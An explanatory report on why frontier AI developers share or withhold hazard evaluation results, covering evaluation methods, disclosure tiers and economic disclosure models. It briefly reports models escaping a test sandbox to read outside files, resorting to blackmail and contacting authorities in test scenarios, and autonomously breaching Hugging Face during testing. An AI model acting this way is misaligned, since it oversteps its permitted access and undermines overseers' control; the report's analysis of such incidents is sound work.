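# Whether frontier AI developers have incentives to share evaluation data and methods

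## What evaluation data and methods are, and who could receive them

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Before releasing a model, they run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do despite its safeguards. Hazard evaluations test for abilities or tendencies that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control. Developers publish some of their findings in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and reports its evaluations and safeguards. They show other findings only to governments or hired testers, and keep the rest private. People disagree about whether developers have reason to share more, partly because "sharing evaluation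 data" can mean several different acts.

### How a hazard evaluation runs

Before releasing a new model, a developer may want to know whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, by what route, and which obstacle the AI would remove for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models contains two threat models for biological weapons. One concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to produce a known weapon. The other concerns a well-resourced team that wants a novel weapon but lacks the rare specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. A model might help the first group a great deal and the second hardly at all, so each threat model needs its own tests.

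The developer then has to turn the threat model into specific questions that an evaluation can plausibly answer, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues put it in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry-funded body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange safety information, distinguishes three main formats. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with automatic scoring. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and adapt as they go. A controlled study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources, and the difference between the groups is the model's "uplift". Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) outlines one such study by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan relevant to the threat. The control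 group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

Testers also have to draw out the model's full abilities through prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), which is called elicitation. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, since a model that refuses to answer scores as badly as one that doesn't know the answer. Anthropic found that refusals lowered its model's scores on several biological tests, so for those tests it used results from an earlier version without the safeguards, though that version also refused occasionally.

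Anthropic's outside experts graded uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). The biology experts' median was 2. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model level with a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0, which suggests that results can depend heavily on the choice of grader. Anthropic had also set a threshold of 0.80 on two long automated tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Whether 0.81 is meaningfully different from 0.80 depends on the statistical uncertainty. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 may not reflect a real difference.

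The developer then weighs the evidence and decides which safeguards to apply. Anthropic, for example, concluded that its model may have crossed the lower of its two thresholds and had not crossed the higher one, and applied safeguards accordingly. A safeguard evaluation then tests whether those safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them.

### What there is to share

At the end of this process, the developer has headline results, session transcripts, test items, elicitation techniques, grading methods, threat models, safeguard test results, and reports of anything that went wrong during testing. The evaluation method consists of the threat model, task design, elicitation, grading and statistics. A firm can share either the method or the results without the other.

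A firm could truthfully claim to have shared its biological evaluation results whether it disclosed very little or a great deal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels at which a firm might disclose its internal evaluations to an outside tester. At the minimal level, the firm makes assertions about its tests, sometimes just a yes or a no. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. At the substantial level, the firm describes its methods, how often it ran the tests, the sample sizes and the confidence intervals. At the comprehensive level, it shares full reports, red-team transcripts and analyses of how well the safeguards worked.

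Guidance on publication favours openness by default. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. For grading, it asks for the formula or code, the prompt for any AI judge, and the instructions to human markers. It would withhold datasets with safety-critical content, attack techniques that could help a malicious user, and test items that might enter the training data of later models and so spoil the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, with a three-page template for developers to fill in.

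The developers' own body draws the line more tightly. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief of March 2025, assigns each kind of information to one of three tiers:

- Open publication: the research question, methods in outline, harmless example tasks, key findings and limitations.
- Trusted networks, which include government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers: fully specified threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation and an outline of elicitation.
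- Private disclosure to those who need the information to act: specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets.

The experts whom the Forum consulted disagreed about whether firms should publish details of their elicitation. Many wanted them public, and the brief suggests, as a fallback, that firms might publish the hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles.

The tier can also depend on the result. If the model in the example proves incapable, some experts want more disclosure so that outsiders can check the claim. If it crosses a threshold, the developer may publish little beyond an overall risk level. Withholding the details in that case makes sense for security, but as a result the public may see the most detail about the tests with the most reassuring outcomes.

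Safeguard results can be divided in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum would publish general risk levels before and after safeguards. It would share a working attack method only with those who can act on it, until the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. Its tiers do not cover incidents during testing. Anthropic's September card reported one in which an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the severity as low. This kind of report reveals little about biology, but it helps show how far anyone can rely on the containment around such tests.

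### Who could receive it

When a developer publishes a finding, everyone can read it, including rivals, would-be attackers and anyone considering a lawsuit, and the developer cannot take it back. Developers therefore give different audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy under which the public gets key information without sensitive details, staff with ordinary clearance get redacted summaries, and the board gets the underlying capability report. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models, is also redacted.

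Sharing with a rival is closer to an exchange, since each firm can offer what the other lacks. Rivals can also share indirectly, and the Frontier Model Forum sees possible value in developers passing private test sets to one another through trusted networks such as the Forum itself.

Government testers often receive the model as well as a report on it. The main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as parties to them. Developers also receive information from the testers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), tests by the two bodies before release found safety problems that developers then fixed. Charnock and colleagues report that, to help the testers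 find such problems, OpenAI and Anthropic have supplied several versions of their safeguards along with design details and known weaknesses.

Other agencies are now involved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that creates a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities. The order also asks participating developers for up to 30 days' early access to covered models. Material that a firm shares in such a process may never become public.

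*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) examines the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to be transparent with the public except where that would increase risk or give away more commercial information than the benefit justified. They also promised to share what they could not publish with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

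Contracted outside evaluators work under terms that the developer negotiates, often with a non-disclosure agreement. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, each covering both the model and information about it. At AL1, the evaluator can query the model, including versions without safeguards, and gets mostly minimal information. AL2 adds fine-tuning and a detailed account of the developer's own methods, and AL3 adds access to the model's internal workings, full reports and transcripts. The time evaluators have matters as much as their level of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week, which was too short to make much use of detailed information.

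Evaluators with several clients carry knowledge from one to another. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this as a benefit because it spreads good practice, while Charnock and colleagues list it as a risk because it might also spread trade secrets.

The table below roughly summarizes the pairings for the biological test. Each cell lists what the recipient learns, then what the firm may gain or lose.

| Item | The public | A rival developer | A government tester | A contracted evaluator |
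|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline results | Whether the firm thinks the model dangerous. Gains trust or alarms customers. | Roughly how capable the model is. Little gain unless the rival reciprocates. | Which models need attention first. Gains goodwill, may invite restrictions. | Whether its own findings agree. Gains corroboration or an awkward contradiction. |
| Transcripts | Possibly hazardous biology. Risks blame for misuse. | How the model reasons and fails. Exposes the product. | Whether a low score means inability or refusal. Gains an expert reading, loses control of it. | Where grading went wrong. Gains corrections, risks a leak. |
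| Test items | What a dangerous question looks like. Loses the test's future value. | A ready-made test. Gives away costly work, gains comparable scores. | A test to run on every firm's models. Gains a common yardstick, may rank badly on it. | Whether the items fit the threat. Gains a better test, risks its reuse elsewhere. |
| Elicitation techniques | How hard the firm tried. Gains credibility, may help misusers. | Know-how that may also improve products. Risks a commercial edge. | How to reproduce the firm's best attempt. Gains a firmer finding, perhaps a worse one. | A head start in a short test window. Gains depth, risks know-how travelling. |
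| Grading methods | What a score means. Gains trust, invites criticism. | How to score its own model alike. Loses little. | Whether firms' scores are comparable. May have to defend lenient marking. | How to re-mark a sample. Gains verification. |
| Threat models | What the firm fears; in full detail, perhaps a plan. Gains understanding, risks misuse. | Dangers it had overlooked. Loses little, gains if the rival avoids a disaster. | Whether the firm's fears match secret intelligence. Gains corrections unavailable elsewhere. | Which step to test. Gains relevance. |
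| Safeguard test results | How well protections hold, and where they fail. Gains trust, may help attackers. | Attacks that may work on its model too. Reveals weakness, may get warnings back. | Where to press hardest. Gains repairs, risks delay. | Which defences to probe. Gains repairs, risks a leak. |
| Incident reports | That testing itself can go wrong. Takes bad press, builds a record of candour. | A fault to look for in its own set-up. Gains if rivals report theirs. | Patterns across firms. May face an inquiry. | How to secure its own set-up. Lowers the chance of a repeat. |

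The losses from sharing evaluation materials differ in kind as well as size. Sharing a detailed threat model costs a firm little commercially but could be very dangerous if it became public, whereas elicitation know-how may be worth the most to a competitor.

### Two opposed views

On one view, a frontier developer has little reason to share anything that the law or its customers don't require. Revealing any result, good or bad, has a disclosure cost, which is what the firm loses through help to rivals, legal exposure and staff time. Belfield notes that companies may regard even a model's expected capability level as commercially sensitive, since competitors could infer performance and cost structure from it. People who hold this view expect firms to publish results that make them look good and withhold the methods that took money and talent to build.

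On the other view, hazard measurement is a common good. Every developer needs to know whether its model could help make a biological weapon, none wins customers by being the only one able to tell, and a disaster with one firm's model would hurt them all. The work is then precompetitive, meaning that rivals can do it together without giving up a market advantage, as drug makers found with toxicology. People who hold this view separate findings about hazards from findings about how to build stronger models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic analysis, also makes this distinction, and in it publishing safety findings has different effects from publishing capability findings.

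## Why developers may keep evaluation results to themselves

A developer that discloses an evaluation takes on nearly all of the downsides, while much of the benefit goes to rivals, governments and the public. This imbalance is the main reason to expect developers to withhold evaluations, even if everyone at the company is honest and worried about the dangers. A safety team might want to publish a biological test in full and still lose the argument to colleagues in security, legal or sales, because each can point to a real loss for the company.

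### What a firm loses by disclosing

A result helps rivals most before the model is released, when only the developer knows how it performs. After release, a rival can buy access and run its own tests, so a published score adds fairly little. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can finish a long simulated cyberattack that no earlier model could finish. A rival that reads about this learns that current methods can reach the ability and that its own similar work is probably worth continuing, which helps it decide how to use scarce computing power. A disappointing score is useful too, since the rival then has less need to hurry its own launch. These benefits are limited because a score doesn't show how the developer built the model, and they become smaller as the release date approaches.

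Test materials keep their commercial value for longer. Developers do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to high scores. A good automated evaluation also consists of realistic tasks and a dependable grader. A rival that obtained a cyber evaluation with its grader could use it to train a model to be better at hacking, or simply at programming. Elicitation techniques also have commercial uses, because the prompts and tools that get the best performance from a model in a hazard test will often do the same in a product.

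It is also hard to predict which safety techniques will make money. Researchers who wanted models to follow human intentions developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train the model. The technique then helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. A company might therefore reasonably treat anything new from its safety team as a possible trade secret.

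Publishing safeguard tests has other drawbacks for developers. A description of how testers got past a filter may show attackers where to start, and it gives business customers a reason to hesitate. Customers can't easily tell whether a competitor that publishes nothing has a better filter, so a firm that reports a failure may look worse than one that has the same weakness and doesn't report it. Something like this seems to have happened to Anthropic in 2025, after it reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios and had contacted the authorities about users' wrongdoing. Some press coverage was hostile to Claude in particular, and some readers thought Anthropic wanted Claude to contact the authorities, although the system card had called such behaviour concerning.

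Good results on hazard evaluations may win a developer few sales. A bank choosing a model cares a great deal about whether it leaks data or invents figures, but has much less reason to pay extra for one that is slightly less likely to contribute to a catastrophe, since that risk falls on everyone, whichever supplier the bank picks. The two kinds of safety overlap to some extent. For example, when a model diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks, it costs the customer money and is also a warning sign for loss of control.

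A high hazard score can also oblige a developer to spend money. If its model crosses a threshold, the developer's own safety policy may require it to strengthen safeguards, tighten security or delay the launch, and a regulator who sees the score may ask for more. Publishing exact figures also lets outsiders dispute the developer's interpretation. Anthropic's model scored so close to a threshold on one biological task that a reader might draw a different conclusion from the company's. A developer that reports only its overall judgment avoids such disputes and gives less material to anyone who later sues.

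Publishing evaluation results also takes work. Somebody has to write up the test, remove hazardous details, check the figures and get approval from security, legal and communications staff. The people who know the test best are usually the ones who need to start testing the next model. Once a firm has published one model's score on a test, readers will notice if the next model's score is missing, so a single disclosure may commit the firm to repeating this work for later models.

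### Why suspicion of silence may not be enough

Customers, investors and regulators know that firms prefer to publish good news, so they could treat a missing result as a bad one. Under certain conditions, this suspicion alone makes every firm disclose, which economists call unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller whose closed box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number, even when it is low.

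The same reasoning applies to evaluations. Suppose every developer has one result between 0 (the worst news for the firm) and 1 (the best), with all values equally likely. A high figure means good news, such as a safeguard that held, not a high hazard score. Outsiders value a firm that discloses at its true figure and a silent firm at the average of all silent firms. If only firms above 0.8 disclose at first, the silent ones average 0.4, and every firm between 0.4 and 0.8 would gain by disclosing. Once they do, the silent firms' average falls to 0.2, and firms between 0.2 and 0.4 have the same reason to disclose. This continues until only a firm at 0 has nothing to gain. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, makes the argument with students' grade averages and proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no firm would gain by changing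 its behaviour.

The conclusion depends on demanding assumptions. Disclosure must be truthful, free, and easy for outsiders to check, and outsiders must know that the firm has the information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, and makes explicit that buyers must be able to detect when he is withholding some. Later economists dropped these assumptions one at a time and found that firms might then stay silent.

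**When disclosure is costly.** The economist Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost, c, that a firm pays if it discloses. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, explains this as the harm to a firm's prospects when competitors, shareholders or employees make use of the information. On the 0-to-1 scale, the solution takes four steps:

1. Firms above some threshold T disclose, and firms below it stay silent.
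2. A firm exactly at T that discloses ends up with T − c.
3. If that firm stays silent, outsiders value it at the average of the silent firms. These are spread evenly between 0 and T, so the average is T/2.
4. The firm at T is indifferent between the two, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the bottom 20% of firms from disclosing, and a cost of 0.3 keeps the bottom 60% from disclosing. At 0.5 or above, no firm discloses. The threshold is twice the cost because silence becomes less damaging as more firms choose it. When firms with fairly good results stay silent along with those with bad ones, the average result among silent firms rises, so firms with slightly better results have less to gain from disclosing. As Zhu notes, outsiders can no longer tell whether a silent firm has bad results or good ones that aren't good enough to justify the cost.

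According to Smith, if firms could decide before seeing their results, they would all prefer to commit to never disclosing them. Outsiders are right on average, so disclosure raises some firms' valuations and lowers others' by the same total amount, and the group as a whole loses the cost of disclosing. When that cost, c, is 0.1, four in five firms disclose, so the average firm is worse off by 0.08. Developers might therefore be comfortable with an industry custom of saying little. Smith adds that this may not be best for society, because when the cost of disclosing consists of helping other firms, those firms benefit. For example, if a firm's disclosure teaches a rival how to test properly for help with biological weapons, in the model this is a loss to the firm that disclosed, though most people would welcome it.

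The model assumes that every firm is certain to have a result, that outsiders know the cost, and that the firm cares only about how outsiders value it now. It also assumes that the cost is the same whatever the result, which seems doubtful for hazard evaluations. Smith's lecture covers models in which the cost comes from other people's reactions. In those models, disclosure depends heavily on whether the firm's good news is also good for its competitors. A firm that has found a cheaper way to produce something will gladly announce it, since rivals may scale back, but one that has found strong demand for a product others also make would rather keep quiet, since rivals may expand.

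Publishing a capability result might discourage a rival, or it might show the rival that a line of research works. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which another party can harm the firm and is more likely to do so after better news, so the firm may disclose only moderate values. A developer could conceivably do the same with biological tests, publishing only middling scores that suggest a scientifically capable model but are too low to alarm a regulator. Smith also covers a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton, in which an established firm discloses when a new competitor would probably enter the market anyway, because silence would then protect very little. By analogy, a developer whose rivals are already competing as hard as they can may have less to lose from publishing capability results than one with a long lead.

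**When outsiders don't know whether there is a result.** Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers would hold back information whose release wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings at all. One explanation is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has any information. A firm that never ran a test has no way to prove this, and a firm with a bad result can pass for one that never ran it. Let p be the chance that a firm has a result, and suppose that disclosure is free:

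1. Firms with a result above T disclose it, and firms with a result below T hide it.
2. The silent group then has two parts. A share 1 − p of all firms have no result, and their average quality is 1/2. A share pT are hiding one, and their average is T/2.
3. Outsiders value a silent firm at the average of the whole group, which is [(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pT].
4. A firm exactly at T is indifferent, so T equals that average. Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0.
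5. The positive solution is T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p.

If p is 0.75, the threshold is 1/3. A quarter of all firms have no result, and another quarter are hiding one. Average quality is 1/2 in the first group and 1/6 in the second, so the average across all silent firms is 1/3, which matches the threshold as the solution requires. The table covers other values of p.

| Chance that a firm has a result | Firms hide results below | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
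|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

In this model, suspicion strongly discourages firms from hiding results, and hiding becomes rarer as outsiders grow surer that a result exists. But even a 1% chance that a firm never ran the test is enough to let firms with results in the bottom 9% stay silent. Nine in ten silent firms are then hiding a bad result, but outsiders can't distinguish them from the firms that never ran the test.

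Smith suggests using the cost explanation when managers plainly have the information, and Dye's when outsiders can't tell whether they do and disclosure costs little. Hazard evaluations seem to include both situations. A developer whose safety policy promises a biological test before each major release almost certainly has a result, so only a cost of disclosure can explain its silence. Outsiders know much less about whether the developer has tested models it uses only internally, tried a new test for deception, or had something go wrong during an evaluation. If Dye's model is a good guide, concealment should be most common for tests that outsiders don't know to ask about.

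Developers may also be able to withhold results when readers' attention is limited. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable items. The buyer assumes that the omitted items are no better than the worst of those reported, but still doesn't learn what they are. A developer that runs many tests and has limited space in a system card is in much the same position as the salesman.

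Unravelling also fails if outsiders can't check a firm's claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify easily, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor, which is too vague to verify. A developer's statement that its model gives no meaningful help to weapon makers is closer to the doctor's claim, unless the developer also reveals the tasks, the elicitation and the grading, which are some of the things it has most reason to protect. A developer with excellent results may therefore be unable to prove them without revealing more than it is willing to, and outsiders then learn little when other developers stay silent.

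Firms probably hide less than these models predict. Smith notes that managers release bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for delay. Anthropic's report that its own AI model escaped a test sandbox doesn't fit their predictions very well either.

### Evidence that firms withhold

The most direct evidence from a frontier developer is an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that papers the company considers strategic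 now wait six months before publication. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper on the Transformer, the model design that OpenAI then used for its GPT models. One current researcher told the Financial Times that it was hard to picture the company releasing that paper today.

The Transformer paper explained how to build something, so it was much more valuable to rivals than a typical test score. But the restrictions apparently covered comparisons between models too. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that the company held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The disclosure models would predict the first, but the second is harder to explain, since a rival's weakness is good news for Google. Perhaps a company that publishes its rivals'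 flaws expects them to publish its flaws in response. These claims rest on the accounts of a small number of scientists, and none of them specifically concerns hazard evaluations.

The six-month wait suggests that some of the costs are temporary. Zhu points out that if the cost of disclosure falls over time, so does the threshold, and a firm will later release what it would withhold now. This delay may do little harm for ordinary research, but a hazard result is less useful months late, because the public has already been using the model and the developer may have a newer one. Delay can also annoy the people who were promised the information. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports a complaint from 60 lawmakers about the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

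In a broader argument from 2025, "safety hoarding" means AI companies holding back important safety research for commercial reasons, which might include fear of bad publicity or regulation, or the wish to market themselves as the safer choice. The argument doesn't cover working attacks and safeguard weaknesses, which there is a good safety reason to keep secret. According to the same argument, benign reasons, such as lack of time or findings too minor for a paper, probably explain most of the safety research that companies don't publish.

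Its evidence, which comes partly from conversations with current and former staff, is mixed. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that approval had become harder to get over several years, especially for work that described a problem without offering a solution. Hazard evaluations often do that. Researchers at Anthropic said that they were largely free to publish, but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. A handful of conversations can't show how common hoarding is. Outsiders can't tell whether a firm is hoarding a result or never got round to writing it up, and in Dye's model firms can stay silent because of this kind of ambiguity.

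The self-driving car industry offers some support for the commercial motive. In interviews reported in 2025, people in that industry said one reason for keeping crash data private was that they saw knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage. This motive may be weaker for AI developers. Passengers care whether a car crashes, so knowing more about safety helps a company sell rides, but few customers choose a chatbot because it scored low on a biological weapons test.

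The fullest account of what firms disclose, and why, is *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). The companies it covers are much smaller than frontier developers and sell AI systems to state and local governments in the United States. A coalition of these governments asks vendors to complete a "FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions about the system's design, data, evaluation and intended use, and keeps a public registry of completed sheets. The researchers scored 39 of the sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

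More than half of the sheets (21 of 39) contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Other vendors gave an overall score but described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. Several vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a large reduction in report-writing time. Vendors were much more forthcoming about what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets received the top mark on that subject.

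In the interviews, vendors said they worried about intellectual property, competitors and public-records laws. One said that anything it wrote to a government "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another said it wouldn't want to include its methods, because "that's our edge". Vendors regarded their prompting strategies and fine-tuning approaches as core competitive assets, and frontier developers use the same kinds of techniques for elicitation. However, the vendor that worried about competitors seeing what it wrote also said that, in its experience, companies that share more with state and local governments get better opportunities.

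It is unclear how far these findings apply to frontier developers. None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees, and one had a single employee. Many built their products on models from larger companies, so they couldn't have answered some of the questions. The FactSheets also serve as advertisements, since potential customers can search the registry. A frontier developer knows far more about its own model and can afford better lawyers, but it also has more valuable secrets, and its bad results attract more attention. The study is probably most informative about which kinds of information firms are willing or reluctant to share.

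### Costs differ from one item to the next

One objection to the withholding view is that it treats all evaluation data as equally costly to share. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that vendors share intended uses and limitations more readily partly because these are less risky to make public. On the 0-to-1 scale of Verrecchia's model, an item that costs 0.05 to share would stay secret only in the worst tenth of cases, while one that costs 0.5 would always stay secret. If the items in a hazard evaluation span that range, developers could have good reason to withhold some and hardly any reason to withhold others.

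Developers probably lose more by sharing elicitation techniques and automatically graded tasks than by sharing most other evaluation information. These can improve a rival's products, may stay useful across several generations of models, and can't be taken back once shared. The incentive to withhold them therefore looks strong. It looks weak for threat models, at least in outline. A rival gains nothing it can sell by learning that another developer is worried about science graduates producing a known pathogen. Sharing that concern is also unlikely to put off customers, and it gives regulators no score to act on. The danger of a detailed threat model leaking is a reason to choose recipients carefully, but it gives a firm no commercial motive to keep the information from other developers.

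The remaining items are harder to classify, partly because the harm to the developer from sharing them depends on form and timing. A written marking guide for human experts gives away little, but a working automated grader can be used to train models. Capability scores are sensitive mainly before a model is released. A safeguard failure is most sensitive before the flaw is fixed, and reporting it afterwards may even reflect well on the developer. For items like these, the potential harm is a better reason to delay sharing than to keep them secret permanently.

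This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, the vendors' most complete answers were about what their products do, which also helped to sell them, so openness about items they lose little by sharing may reflect marketing more than willingness to share. Second, outsiders can't interpret a low score unless they know how hard the developer tried to raise it, so secrecy about elicitation makes the results a firm does publish less useful. The Frontier Model Forum's fallback of publishing the hours spent on elicitation would help somewhat, since it would give readers a rough measure of effort without revealing the technique to rivals.

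## Why developers may share: hazard measurement as a common good, and the precedent of drug toxicology

A developer that keeps its tests secret usually has to do without its rivals' tests too. This could be a serious loss, because frontier developers are trying to answer much the same questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of them released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The case for sharing is that developers could get better tests for less money by building them together, and that each benefits when the others test well.

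### What a shared test is worth

Good hazard tests are expensive to build. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that a client had asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company run by Chris Canal, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. Canal said that to build the test responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws. A single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. At that rate, a test with 50 zero-days would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, not counting the grader or computing time. If six developers each commissioned their own version, they would together pay six times as much and might bid against one another for the same flaws.

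Copying the finished test costs almost nothing, though each developer still has to pay for the computing power to run it on its own model. Sharing zero-days also makes a leak more likely with each additional holder. The cost of building tests may fall, too. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. If models can do this safely, developers will save less by sharing.

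Developers might still want to build tests together, because splitting the cost can make a test worthwhile for each of them. Suppose that a test costs 12 to build and is worth 5 to each of six developers. A developer that builds it alone loses 7, so nobody does. If the six split the cost equally, each pays 2, for a net gain of 3.

This arrangement can fail even if disclosure has no downside. A developer that expects to receive the test without contributing would rather let only the other five contribute, because it then gains 5 instead of 3. If enough developers reason like this, nobody builds the test. One remedy is to give the test only to developers that contributed, so that each must choose between gaining 3 and gaining nothing.

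Members may also lose some amount, d, by contributing, if they have to tell one another which threats worry them or how their models scored while the group was checking that the test worked. Each member then gains 5 − 2 − d, so sharing stops once d is greater than 3. The loss may differ between members. A leading developer that would lose 4 by disclosing won't pay an equal share, but it would still gain 1 if the other five let it in free. Those five would pay 2.4 each, the same as if the leader had stayed out, and they might get a better test with its help.

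A developer's loss from disclosure probably also depends on how many rivals see the material. Suppose each member loses e for every other member in the group. In a group of n developers, each gains 5 − 12/n − e(n − 1), which gives the following limits.

| Developers in the group | Each pays | Each gains before disclosure costs | Sharing stops when the cost per rival exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | −1 | Never worthwhile |
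| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |

At a disclosure cost of 0.63 per rival, four or five developers could share profitably but six couldn't. Disclosure costs may therefore shrink a sharing group before they end sharing altogether. Outside money has the opposite effect. If a government paid half the cost of the test, each of six developers would pay only 1 and could bear a total disclosure cost of 4 instead of 3.

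The weakest assumption here is that the work is precompetitive, so that the test is worth 5 to every developer no matter how many rivals have it. This would be false if customers paid more for a model because its maker was the only developer able to test its models properly, but few customers seem to choose a model for that reason.

### How one firm's accident affects the others

A shared test is valuable partly because it can prevent dangerous failures at other companies. When a chatbot can't do an ordinary task, the customer can quickly check whether a competitor's does better, so the failure helps the competitor. Dangerous failures are much rarer, and a competitor can't easily show that its own model would have behaved differently. After one, customers may lose confidence in AI models generally, and legislators may restrict all of them. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models,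 acting autonomously during safety testing, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other developers also test their models' hacking abilities, and would have struggled to prove that the same thing couldn't happen to them.

A developer that has already built a test might therefore benefit from giving it to a rival. Suppose the developer would lose 200 from a disaster at the rival, and the test makes that disaster one percentage point less likely. Giving the test away is then worth 2 to the developer, and it should do so if it would lose less than that by disclosing the test. The same reasoning suggests that developers will spend too little on building tests, because each one pays the full cost of its own work and receives only part of the benefit.

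It is unclear how much of their reputation developers share. The hostile coverage of Claude's blackmail in tests, for example, could have led customers to switch to a rival. Customers can also compare some safety behaviour quite easily, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests, so developers compete on it. The argument from shared reputation is probably strongest for disasters large enough to change the law, which are also the ones hazard evaluations are meant to prevent.

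### How drug companies tested one another's methods

Joint work can also make a test more credible to regulators, which was a major reason drug companies cooperated on toxicology. By the early 2000s, many had developed their own laboratory methods for predicting whether a new drug would be harmful. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could make only limited use of these methods because no independent party had validated them, according to Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006). C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* explains that the methods also differed between companies, which left regulators unsure which to prefer. A company could do little about either problem by improving its own test.

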